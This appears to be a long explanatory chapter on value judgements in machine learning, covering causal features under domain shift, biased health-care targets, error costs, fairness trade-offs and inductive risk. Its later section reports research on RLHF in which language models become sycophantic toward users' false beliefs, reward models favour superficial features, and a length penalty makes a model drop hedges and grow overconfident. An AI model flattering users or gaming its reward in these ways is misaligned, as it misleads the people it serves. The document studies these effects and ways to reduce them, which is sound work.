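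For example, one task is to predict whether a person has diabetes, with racial groups as the domains. Of the 25 features, four counted as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features also included obesity and diet, which influence diabetes but may change after a diagnosis. Six features, such as high blood pressure, counted as effects of diabetes.

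In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the old domains and the new one, within the margin of error. The drop in accuracy between domains was no smaller for models restricted to causal features, except in the task of predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model mostly predicted the same outcome for everyone. Five tasks had features that were effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. Invariant risk minimisation and similar methods did not improve on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt applied invariant causal prediction to six tasks, and it found causes in only one.

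The narrow set of causal features had a disadvantage that has little to do with causality. In the task about hospital deaths, it contained five of the 7,491 features, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone. The wider set allows a fairer comparison, and its drops in accuracy were indistinguishable from those with all features in 15 of the 16 tasks.

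Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, looked for an explanation, and a later presentation of their work, *When Shifts Happen*, gives accuracies in new domains for Nastl and Hardt's three sets of features:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
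| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

The first two methods do considerably better with the wide set than with the narrow one. Adding the remaining features makes little difference and slightly hurts the neural network. So the results are strong evidence against using only the few features that are certainly causal, but much weaker evidence that non-causal features are valuable in themselves.

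Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of additional features to hidden confounders. For example, whether a household receives food stamps depends on rules that differ between American states. When the distribution of an unrecorded confounder changes, the relation between the known causes and the outcome changes too, so an invariance method has no stable relation to find. A non-causal feature can then help by acting as a proxy for the confounder. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within every environment but falls with X in the pooled data. A model trained on X alone learned the pooled relation, and methods designed to find invariance behaved similarly.

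Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that Nastl and Hardt's causal features were often the least stable. In the income task, the relation between income and two "causal" features, place of birth and race, differed greatly between domains. Machlanski and colleagues infer that these features are either not causal or confounded. Many non-causal features had a stable relation to the outcome, so it is unsurprising that they helped prediction. In a simulation where the relation between non-causal features and the outcome reverses, the causal feature alone predicts better.

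This objection explains the result, but the practical problem remains. An analyst who wants to use causal features has to choose them from an incomplete dataset using available knowledge, as Nastl and Hardt did. Checking the features for stability first would help prediction, but the experiment would no longer test whether causal knowledge helps.

Nastl and Hardt also do not dispute that, in theory, a model based on the true causes has the smallest possible worst-case error when interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large. But the same model can have a much larger error than necessary in a mild environment. Their simulations confirm that causal features predict better only after a strong shift.

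*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) works out what this means for an analyst with a few labelled cases from the new environment. The example is predicting skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. Predictions based on the causes of skin cancer are stable across the two populations. If a symptom looks the same in both, adding it to the causes keeps the predictions stable and may make them much more accurate. The analyst knows the causal graph but not whether the symptom meets this condition.

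For linear models, they prove that the new cases can settle such a choice if the candidates' errors differ by more than about

log(number of candidates) / (number of new cases),

up to a constant factor. With 100 new cases and two candidates, the errors have to differ by something on the order of 0.01. If the difference is much smaller, no algorithm can reliably pick the better candidate. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so this is where even incomplete causal knowledge pays off.

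### What a robust agent must have learned

These experiments seem to conflict with a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Richens and Everitt prove there that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes nearly optimal decisions under many changes to that environment. If robustness requires causal knowledge, one might expect causal features to predict better in new domains.

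A simplified example shows why such a theorem can hold. A program decides whether a hospital treats its pneumonia patients at home or on the ward. It has data on what share of them is severely ill, but not on which ones are. On the ward, 2% of all patients die. At home, 20% of the severely ill patients die and none of the others. Home treatment is therefore better when fewer than 10% of the patients are severely ill, so a program that decides optimally for every share has to switch at 10%.

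Someone who varies the share can now infer the effect of treatment from the point at which the program's decisions switch. If the program switches at 10%, and patients with mild pneumonia are safe at home, severely ill patients must be ten times as likely to die at home as on the ward. If it switches between 9% and 11%, the ratio is between about 9 and 11. The decisions therefore contain information about the effect of treatment, even if nobody programmed it in. But if the share is only ever 2% or 5%, a program can decide perfectly without this information, because any switching point above 5% gives the same decisions.

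Nastl and Hardt's tests resemble the case with two shares because they expose each model to a few naturally different domains, not to a large set of deliberate changes. Most models also lost accuracy in the new domain, so they did not meet the theorem's definition of robustness.

The theorem also concerns what an agent knows, whereas the experiments restricted which features a model could use. A model restricted to the causes of lung cancer cannot use a cough as evidence, but a doctor with a perfect causal model of the disease would still ask about one, because she would know that cancer causes coughing. She would also know when to disregard it, for example during an influenza outbreak.

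Nastl and Hardt mention two tasks for which other research suggests that causal methods could improve predictions in new domains. One is predicting who would die of pneumonia outside the hospital.

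## Where do value judgements enter a model?

Even a model that predicts equally well in every hospital depends on value judgements. A "low risk" label next to a patient's name depends on what the developers chose to predict, whose records they used, how bad they considered each error, where they put the cut-off, and how they compared groups of patients. The fitted model contains the numbers these choices produced, but not the choices themselves. For example, an if-then rule from the Pittsburgh project does not show the penalty the researchers set for wrongly calling a patient low-risk.

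### What to predict

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The software computes a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

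The score is supposed to reflect health needs, but the software predicts how much a patient's care will cost in the coming year. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, their care went on to cost $5,147 and $4,995 respectively. However, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and their diabetes, blood pressure and anaemia were also worse across the range of scores.

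The discrepancy arises because less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, discrimination and distrust of the health system. Whatever the reasons, an accurate prediction of cost will underestimate Black patients' needs.

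To measure the consequences, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation uses recorded conditions that a model would not have when making its predictions, so a second experiment gives a better idea of what different software could achieve. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

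| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is the best at finding what its developers trained it to find, but only by a modest margin. The share of Black patients almost doubles from the first model to the last. Comparing accuracy cannot settle which model to use, because measuring accuracy requires picking a target first.

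Obermeyer and colleagues do not consider cost an absurd thing to predict, since the programme is partly meant to save money. A health system that aims to help the sickest patients has reason to predict chronic conditions instead. One that aims to help the patients who would benefit most needs to know what the programme would change for each patient, which is a causal question. Developers avoid this question by assuming that patients with the greatest needs also benefit the most.

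The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a target that combined health and cost, with the same kind of model and the same inputs, reduced this excess by 84%.

Other targets raise similar problems. Police software predicts recorded crime, which depends partly on how closely the police watch a group. Hiring software may predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect the supervisors' prejudices. Developers who train a model on people's ratings of its answers also have to decide whose ratings to use.

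### Whose records to use

Because training minimises the average loss, each group of people counts in proportion to its share of the records. Suppose 95% of the records come from a large group and 5% from a small one. One model is wrong for 10% of the large group and 30% of the small group, and another is wrong for 11% and 15%. Their average error rates are 11.0% and 11.2%, so training favours the first model. If each group supplied half of the records, the averages would be 20% and 13%, and training would favour the second.

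Even when the records are representative of the population, someone has to choose how much weight to give each group's errors. If the smaller of two groups makes up 5% of the population, representative records give it a weight of 5%. Whether halving its error rate is worth one more error per hundred people in the larger group is a value judgement.

Developers also have to decide when their training data resemble the cases the model will be used on closely enough. *Values in Machine Learning*, by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2025), discusses a program from 1989 that read handwritten digits. Its developers trained it on postcodes from letters that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and found that it failed on some writing styles missing from these data. Whether letters from Buffalo are good enough depends on who will use the program and what happens when it misreads a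 digit.

### What errors cost and where to cut

Many models output a probability p, for example that a patient has a certain disease. A doctor then has to decide at what probability to act, say by ordering a biopsy. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm, meaning a biopsy for a healthy patient, and c_FN the cost of a missed case. "Cost" includes any kind of harm, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_FP, because acting is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. The expected cost of waiting is p × c_FN. Acting is better if

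(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

which is the same as

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. A cut-off of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad, so somebody who keeps it because it is the software's default is acting as if they were. Conversely, anyone who uses a cut-off t is treating a missed case as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm.

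With the Pittsburgh project's highest ratio of 80, a patient should count as low-risk only if the probability of death is below 1/81, or about 1.2%. This is close to the 1% that the clinicians wanted, although they meant an average over the whole low-risk group.

Judging how bad an error is depends partly on causal knowledge. Missing a disease is very bad if early treatment would cure it, but much less bad if treatment would achieve nothing. A doctor who knows what treatment would achieve still needs to weigh a cure against the pain and risk of unnecessary biopsies.

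Developers can also build the costs of errors into training. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) describes a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. The model can reject a customer who would have repaid or accept one who will not. A bank that values security will assign a higher cost to wrong acceptances, while one keen to take risks will assign a higher cost to wrong rejections. Training on the same records then produces two different models. If the developers specify no costs, training counts both errors equally.

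This can change what the output means. Suppose the developers of the disease model use the squared error and multiply it by nine for patients who have the disease. The best output for a patient whose true probability is p is then

9p / (9p + 1 − p).

For p = 0.1 this is 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 leads to the same decisions as a cut-off of 0.1 in an ordinary model. But the output combines the evidence with a judgement about missed cases, so a doctor who reads it as a probability will wrongly believe that the patient has an even chance of being ill.

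Measures of performance can involve judgements about errors too. If 1% of patients have cancer, a model that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate and useless. Karaca therefore recommends other measures for rare conditions, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of cancer cases that the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. He regards the reasons for choosing a measure as purely epistemic, meaning that they concern only knowledge and truth. This is doubtful in the case of the F1 score, which equals

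2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of cases found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. For a given TP, one more missed case lowers the score exactly as much as one more false alarm. A hospital that considers a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm would therefore need a different measure.

### How to treat groups

COMPAS is a tool that estimates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica cited differences between its error rates for Black and White defendants as evidence of racial bias. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that such differences can be unavoidable. The argument involves four quantities for each group:

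- **Base rate (p):** the share of people who reoffend.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- **False-negative rate (FNR):** the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk label.
- **False-positive rate (FPR):** the share of people who do not reoffend but get a high-risk label, out of all who do not reoffend.

A share p × (1 − FNR) of the group reoffends and has a high-risk label, and a share (1 − p) × FPR has the label without reoffending. The PPV is the first share divided by the sum of both. Solving for the false-positive rate gives

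FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates have to differ. In the following invented example, each group has 3,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend (base rate) | 1,500 (50%) | 900 (30%) |
| Reoffend and have a high-risk label | 1,050 | 630 |
| Do not reoffend but have a high-risk label | 700 | 420 |
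| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False-negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 20% |

A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk in group A as in group B. A tool with a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 30% in both groups would avoid this. But then 78% of people labelled high-risk would reoffend in group A and only 60% in group B, so a judge would have reason to read the same label differently depending on the group. If the groups reoffend at different rates, all three measures can be equal across groups only in extreme cases, for example if the tool never produces false positives.

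COMPAS showed the pattern in the table. Chouldechova found that its high-risk label was about equally reliable for both races at cut-offs of 4 or higher, but its error rates differed between the races at every cut-off.

Reporting scores instead of labels does not solve the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions. The scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score x in both groups, and people who do not reoffend should have the same average score y. The average score in a group with base rate p is px + (1 − p)y, and calibration requires this to equal p. Therefore

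y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p).

The left side is the same for both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means the scores predict every outcome perfectly.

Somebody therefore has to decide which measure matters most. A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about the false-positive rate, especially if a high-risk label leads to a harsher sentence. A judge may care more that the label means the same for everyone. Developers who ignore this choice still produce a tool with particular error rates for each group.

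Any problem with the target also affects the measures. The health software's scores were well calibrated for cost in both groups, so a check of cost predictions alone would have found almost no bias. If the police watch one group more closely, that group's recorded base rate may be too high. Some researchers instead define fairness in terms of causes, which requires a causal model and further judgements about which causal influences are acceptable.

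### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science discussed the consequences of errors long before courts and hospitals used machine learning. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. The risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim later became known as inductive risk. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier steps in research, such as choosing methods and interpreting data, because mistakes there can also cause harm.

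Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, applies this argument to machine learning. Sterkenburg recounts one of her examples, a program that recognises human shapes. People would accept more errors from it if it switched on an office light than if it helped a self-driving car avoid pedestrians, even if the program and the images were the same.

Karaca adds that inductive risk matters when developers build a model as well as when somebody decides whether to use it, because the consequences of errors influence the fitted parameters. Justin Biddle, who studied tools for predicting reoffending, finds value judgements at six stages, from framing the problem to deciding how much to disclose about the finished system. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that higher inductive risk also calls for more thorough testing and more transparency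 about how a model works, so how much explanation is enough depends partly on how bad an error would be.

### Can the model leave the values to its user?

In 1956 Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others, without accepting or rejecting the hypothesis themselves. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child and a vet wants to give it to a monkey. If a scientist declared the vaccine safe or unsafe, the doctor and the vet would have to use the same verdict, although a mistake would be much worse for the child. If the scientist reports a probability instead, each can decide separately. When the probability of active virus is 0.5%, a doctor who tolerates at most 0.1% will reject the batch, while a vet who tolerates 5% will use it.

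The formula for the cut-off supports Jeffrey's division of labour. A model that outputs well-calibrated probabilities can serve hospitals that disagree about how serious a missed case is, as long as its developers do not build their own view into training. Karaca accepts part of this division. He thinks that measuring how well a model fits the test data does not involve social values, but judging whether the fit is good enough for a particular use does.

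Critics reply that probabilities already depend on value judgements. Douglas's extension of the argument implies this, and Daniel Steel argues that anyone who assigns a probability must first accept certain data, background knowledge and a statistical model, each of which could be wrong. Eric Winsberg makes a similar point about climate models, whose developers have to choose between approximations that carry different risks of error. Wendy Parker thinks Winsberg exaggerates how much social values influence the resulting estimates. The reply is therefore stronger in some cases than in others, because a developer's choice of approximation may make little practical difference.

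The choice of target is a clearer difficulty for machine learning. A probability is always the probability of some outcome, so someone has to choose which outcome the model predicts. A hospital that receives predictions of cost can change the cut-off, but the predictions will still be of cost, not health.

Obermeyer and colleagues provide some evidence of how much users correct for a model's target in practice. Doctors at the hospital saw additional information about patients whose scores were above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected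 enrolment, which limited what the doctors could correct. Still, leaving the decision to users in this hospital did little to change the effect of the target.

Sometimes the data also don't support a single probability. Suppose the data and defensible assumptions only show that a patient's risk lies between 2% and 14%, and the cut-off for treatment is 10%. A doctor who guards against the worst case will treat the patient, while one who relies on the midpoint of 8% will not. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) deals with decisions like this, where the data only narrow the answer to a range. The doctor needs a rule for acting on a range, and such rules differ in how cautious they are, so developers who report only 8% are choosing the rule for the doctor.

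Johnson considers a weaker version of Jeffrey's position, in which only updating probabilities on a fixed set of evidence is free of values. She allows that this might be defensible, but argues that a program restricted to this step would be of very little use. Sterkenburg, following other philosophers, points out that Jeffrey himself saw "great difficulties" in the view that scientists should only supply probabilities.

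Developers could instead publish their value judgements along with the model. Nyrup (2022) argues in *The limits of value transparency in machine learning* that doing this after the fact works well only for judgements about how to formulate the problem, such as the choice to predict cost. It works less well for inductive risk, or when a system finds an unintended way to score well on its stated objective.

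### Does underdetermination make every model value-laden?

A more general argument for why values are necessary is that data never determine which model is correct. The pictures of stars and moons discussed earlier are an example of this problem, known as underdetermination, because rules based on shape, position and size fitted them equally well. Johnson argues that any program that generalises from examples needs assumptions that the data do not supply, such as a preference for simple rules. Defenders of value-free science would reply that these assumptions reflect only epistemic values, which serve the search for truth.

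Johnson doubts that anyone can separate epistemic values from social ones. If developers have to justify preferring simplicity to some other virtue, they will eventually appeal to the program's purpose, which is partly a social matter. A preference that seems neutral can also have social content. Sterkenburg describes Johnson's example of a sleeping drug whose trials ignored metabolic differences between men and women. Treating the male body as typical was simpler, but it led women to take doses that were too high.

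Dotan (2018), in *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, reaches a similar conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorem. In one version of the theorem, for every learning method there are possible situations in which it will probably produce a model with a high error rate. Developers therefore cannot choose a method for its accuracy without assuming something about the situation. Dotan argues that other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, cannot guide the choice unless they can be justified independently of accuracy, and that social and other non-epistemic values are natural candidates for guiding it.

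Sterkenburg thinks both arguments reach their conclusions too quickly. An assumption that goes beyond the data can just express what the developers believe about their subject. For example, the developers of the digit reader assumed that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere, and designed their network accordingly. Their reason was epistemic, since they thought the assumption was true of handwriting and would make the program more accurate.

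He also denies that we must rely on values wherever we have no further epistemic justification. David Hume argued that nothing ultimately justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. If Hume was right, social values do not justify it either. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that developers need assumptions, but these can be beliefs about the problem at hand. A stronger version, in which all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy, treats all possible learning situations as equally likely, which amounts to assuming from the start that the data contain nothing to learn.

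Sterkenburg still concludes that purely epistemic reasons cannot settle every choice in practice. The developers of the digit reader minimised the squared error because their training method could not work directly with the number of misread digits. They also had to choose the network's initial weights, and their choice was reasonable but not clearly better than every alternative. He leaves open whether such practical reasons count among the social and ethical values Johnson has in mind. If they do not, this part of his argument shows only that developers make some choices for convenience, a much weaker claim than Johnson's.

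He analyses the learning method and sets aside the choice of problem, the data and the decision to use the finished model. He admits that these are hard to separate from it in real projects, so social values may influence the learning method through them. He also does not assess the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest argument of this kind.

That argument does not depend on the disputed claims about underdetermination. Even if the data determined every probability exactly, the formula for the cut-off would still include how bad each of the two kinds of error is, which the data do not provide. A post office could accept a rate of misread digits that would be intolerable in a hospital using the same program to read handwritten doses, even if both knew the rate precisely.

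## Can a model learn value judgements from human ratings?

Developers first use standard machine learning to fit a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word in a huge collection of texts. They then usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Views about what makes an answer good thus enter the training data directly, which seems to supply what the pneumonia models lacked. But the training turns these views into one more thing to predict, namely which answers people approve of.

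### How ratings become a score

Raters see two answers to the same question, a and b, and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Suppose a user wrongly believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Answer a agrees with the user and answer b corrects the mistake. If 73% of raters prefer a, the best-fitting score for a is about 1 higher than the score for b, because σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The scores could be 2 and 1 or 102 and 101, since only the difference matters. Fitting minimises the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), a prediction error like those in earlier sections. The data record which answer each rater preferred, but not why they preferred it.

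Next, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers also penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Say the language model originally agreed with the user 20% of the time and corrected the mistake 80% of the time. With β = 1, it will agree 40% of the time after training, and with β = 1/4 it will agree 93% of the time. A preference that more than a quarter of the raters did not share has then become almost universal. Developers can also leave the language model as it is, have it write N answers and return the one with the highest score, which is known as best-of-N.

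### What goes with approval

A reward model can favour a bad feature for two reasons. Long answers may contain more information, so a model can learn to reward length even if raters only cared about the information. This is a shortcut, like the grass around the cows. But raters may also like an answer because it agrees with the user. Agreement then causes approval without making the answer better, so even a perfect causal model of approval would reward it.

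Some of these patterns are easy to find in the data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, for features that predict which answers are preferred. In one of its six parts, nine of the ten strongest predictors were features like length and formatting rather than particular words.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench2 ranking at the time. To measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, they took questions for which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy in choosing it over a wrong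 answer fell by 22.6% on average. The oldest model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, penalised correct answers for being long.

Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation of an answer. This did not work for sycophancy, because the change also made the model favour agreement less when the user was right, or had other unwanted side effects. Users are often right, so agreement is partly a sign that an answer is correct.

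Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied what happens when developers optimise such scores. For each question containing a false suggestion from the user, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then applied best-of-N, which selects the highest-scoring of N answers, to a different set of answers. Optimising harder by choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement scored higher, and rarer on the others. Researchers designed the questions to mislead, so the 30–40% figure is not an estimate for ordinary conversations.

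Subtracting points for an unwanted feature can reduce it but make other faults worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length while training a small language model with 3 billion parameters. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty had caused neither change. Their explanation is that hedging takes up space and reward models score confident answers higher, so a language model penalised for length drops its hedges.

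A test of the reward model alone might miss this, because it uses a fixed set of answers, while a language model trained on the new scores starts writing different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that only shifts the bias to another feature, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They examined 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show it had succeeded.

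### Rewarding the causes of quality

Several research groups have tried to make reward models respond only to what makes an answer good. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add a penalty to the reward model's training. Developers first name a feature that should not matter, such as length, and group the answers by it. The penalty grows with the difference between the groups' score distributions. One version compares the groups across all answers. A "conditional" version compares them separately within the preferred answers and within the rejected answers, so it still allows preferred answers to be longer on average.

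To test this on sycophancy, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained language models on the resulting scores and drew 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.67% of the questions. That share fell to 62.64% with the first version of the penalty and 19.78% with the conditional version.

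However, the user's suggestion was correct in all of these questions. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase, but it did not test whether the language model would contradict a user who was wrong. The penalty can also remove useful information. When models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the conditional version lowered average accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the other version raised it to 88%. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work.

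In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) change the training data instead, and do not need a list of irrelevant features. They ask a language model which qualities matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and have it rewrite answers so that one of these qualities gets better or worse while as little else as possible changes. They then train the reward model to score the better version in each pair higher. They also pair up answers under an unrelated question, for example two answers about volcanoes under a question about tax, and label them as ties, so that the reward model has to ignore other differences between the answers.

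With one 9-billion-parameter model, the new method raised accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, from 81.22% to 87.84%. An earlier method that also added artificial pairs reached 82.54%. The new method had a higher average score than the earlier one in all six comparisons, but a lower score on difficult conversations in three of them. Srivastava and colleagues also used it to choose the best of 32 answers. GPT-4 judged its choice better than an ordinary reward model's in 45% of cases and worse in 22%, with ties in the rest. The main experiments did not include reinforcement learning, where the length penalty of Lamparth and colleagues caused problems.

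Two methods change the reward model itself. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the internal representation of an answer into a causal and a non-causal part, and reports that this makes scores depend less on length and sycophantic phrases. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) rewards answers from which a model can predict the intent of the question. This improved the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model by 3.6%.

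All of these methods depend on a decision about what counts as quality. In Wang and colleagues' method, developers name the features that should not matter, while Srivastava and colleagues leave the choice of qualities to a language model. Comparing ratings with and without a feature could show whether the feature causes approval, but whether it should is a value judgement. For instance, a reassuring tone might be a distraction in an answer about tax but part of what makes an answer to a grieving person good.

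### Writing the principles down

Developers can also state their value judgements in a list of principles and have a language model compare answers according to it. The model's verdicts then replace or supplement those of human raters. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published a long document of this kind, which it calls a constitution. Anyone can read there that Claude should not be sycophantic, and can object to any of the principles. It is much harder to tell from the text how much each principle counts when two conflict.

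Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned this constitution into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They used 89 of these in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and enabling harm has a weight of −3, one more point of harm cancels out three more points of helpfulness. These weights are visible to readers and express the same kind of judgement as the costs of errors in the cut-off formula.

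To find starting weights, the researchers gave the constitution to three language models, had each rank a set of answers, and fitted the weights to these rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was negative only for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. It was close to zero for Alibaba's Qwen and positive for Google's Gemma.

A fitted weight is still only a correlation, like the weight on asthma in the pneumonia models. Gemma may have ranked sycophantic answers highly because of something else they had in common. Testing what a criterion does requires changing its weight. Gaebler and colleagues increased the penalty on sycophancy, left the other weights alone, and trained each language model on the answers that now scored highest. They then asked each model to rate the same text twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it.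 The difference between the two ratings tended to be smaller when the penalty was stronger, even for types of text that were not in the training data, but it did not disappear.

Other changes had side effects. On questions chosen because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, a higher weight on helpfulness made answers more helpful but also more harmful. It also made some models' answers more liberal. The researchers tested only a few of the criteria. They also trained the models on selected answers instead of using reinforcement learning, which might exploit flaws in the criteria more aggressively.

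These experiments changed the weights but not the wording of the constitution, so they do not show what any one sentence in it does. Developers could test a sentence by deleting it and having the same model rank the same answers again. If the rankings change by more than they do between repeated runs with the full text, the sentence affects them. To learn whether it also affects the finished system, developers would have to train several language models with the sentence and several without it. A lack of change would not prove that the model ignores the principle, because another sentence may have the same effect. For example, a rule against flattery may add nothing if another rule already requires honesty.

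### Whose ratings, and how to combine them

Written principles and ratings both come from particular people. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that neither settles whose values a model should reflect. The choice of raters can matter even for factual questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that training leads to more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own questions, because they share the misconceptions in those questions. If they are right, independent raters would be better at recognising mistakes, but they might know less about what the person asking needed.

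Raters also disagree, and a single score doesn't show how. If 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, the reward model scores the blunt answer 0.41 higher. The difference would be the same if every rater were undecided and chose the blunt answer 60% of the time. In the first case, a language model could serve both groups by asking which kind of answer a user wants. But training on the score, with β at 0.1 and the two answers equally likely at first, will make it give the blunt answer 98% of the time.

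Sometimes no set of scores can represent what the raters want. Imagine three equally large groups and three answers. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Scores can't match all three majorities, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must also score higher than C. With equal numbers of ratings for each pair, the best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score and predicts that raters are indifferent, although each rater has a clear preference. More ratings from the same groups would not change this. Somebody has to choose a rule for combining the rankings, and different rules can favour different groups.

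## What do the usual explanation methods explain?

Nobody can understand a reward model, or most other neural networks, by looking at its weights, so developers often apply an explanation method to the finished model. The most common methods change or remove some of the model's inputs and measure how its output changes. They differ in how they choose the replacement values, and this choice determines what the result explains.

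### LIME: a simple model around one case

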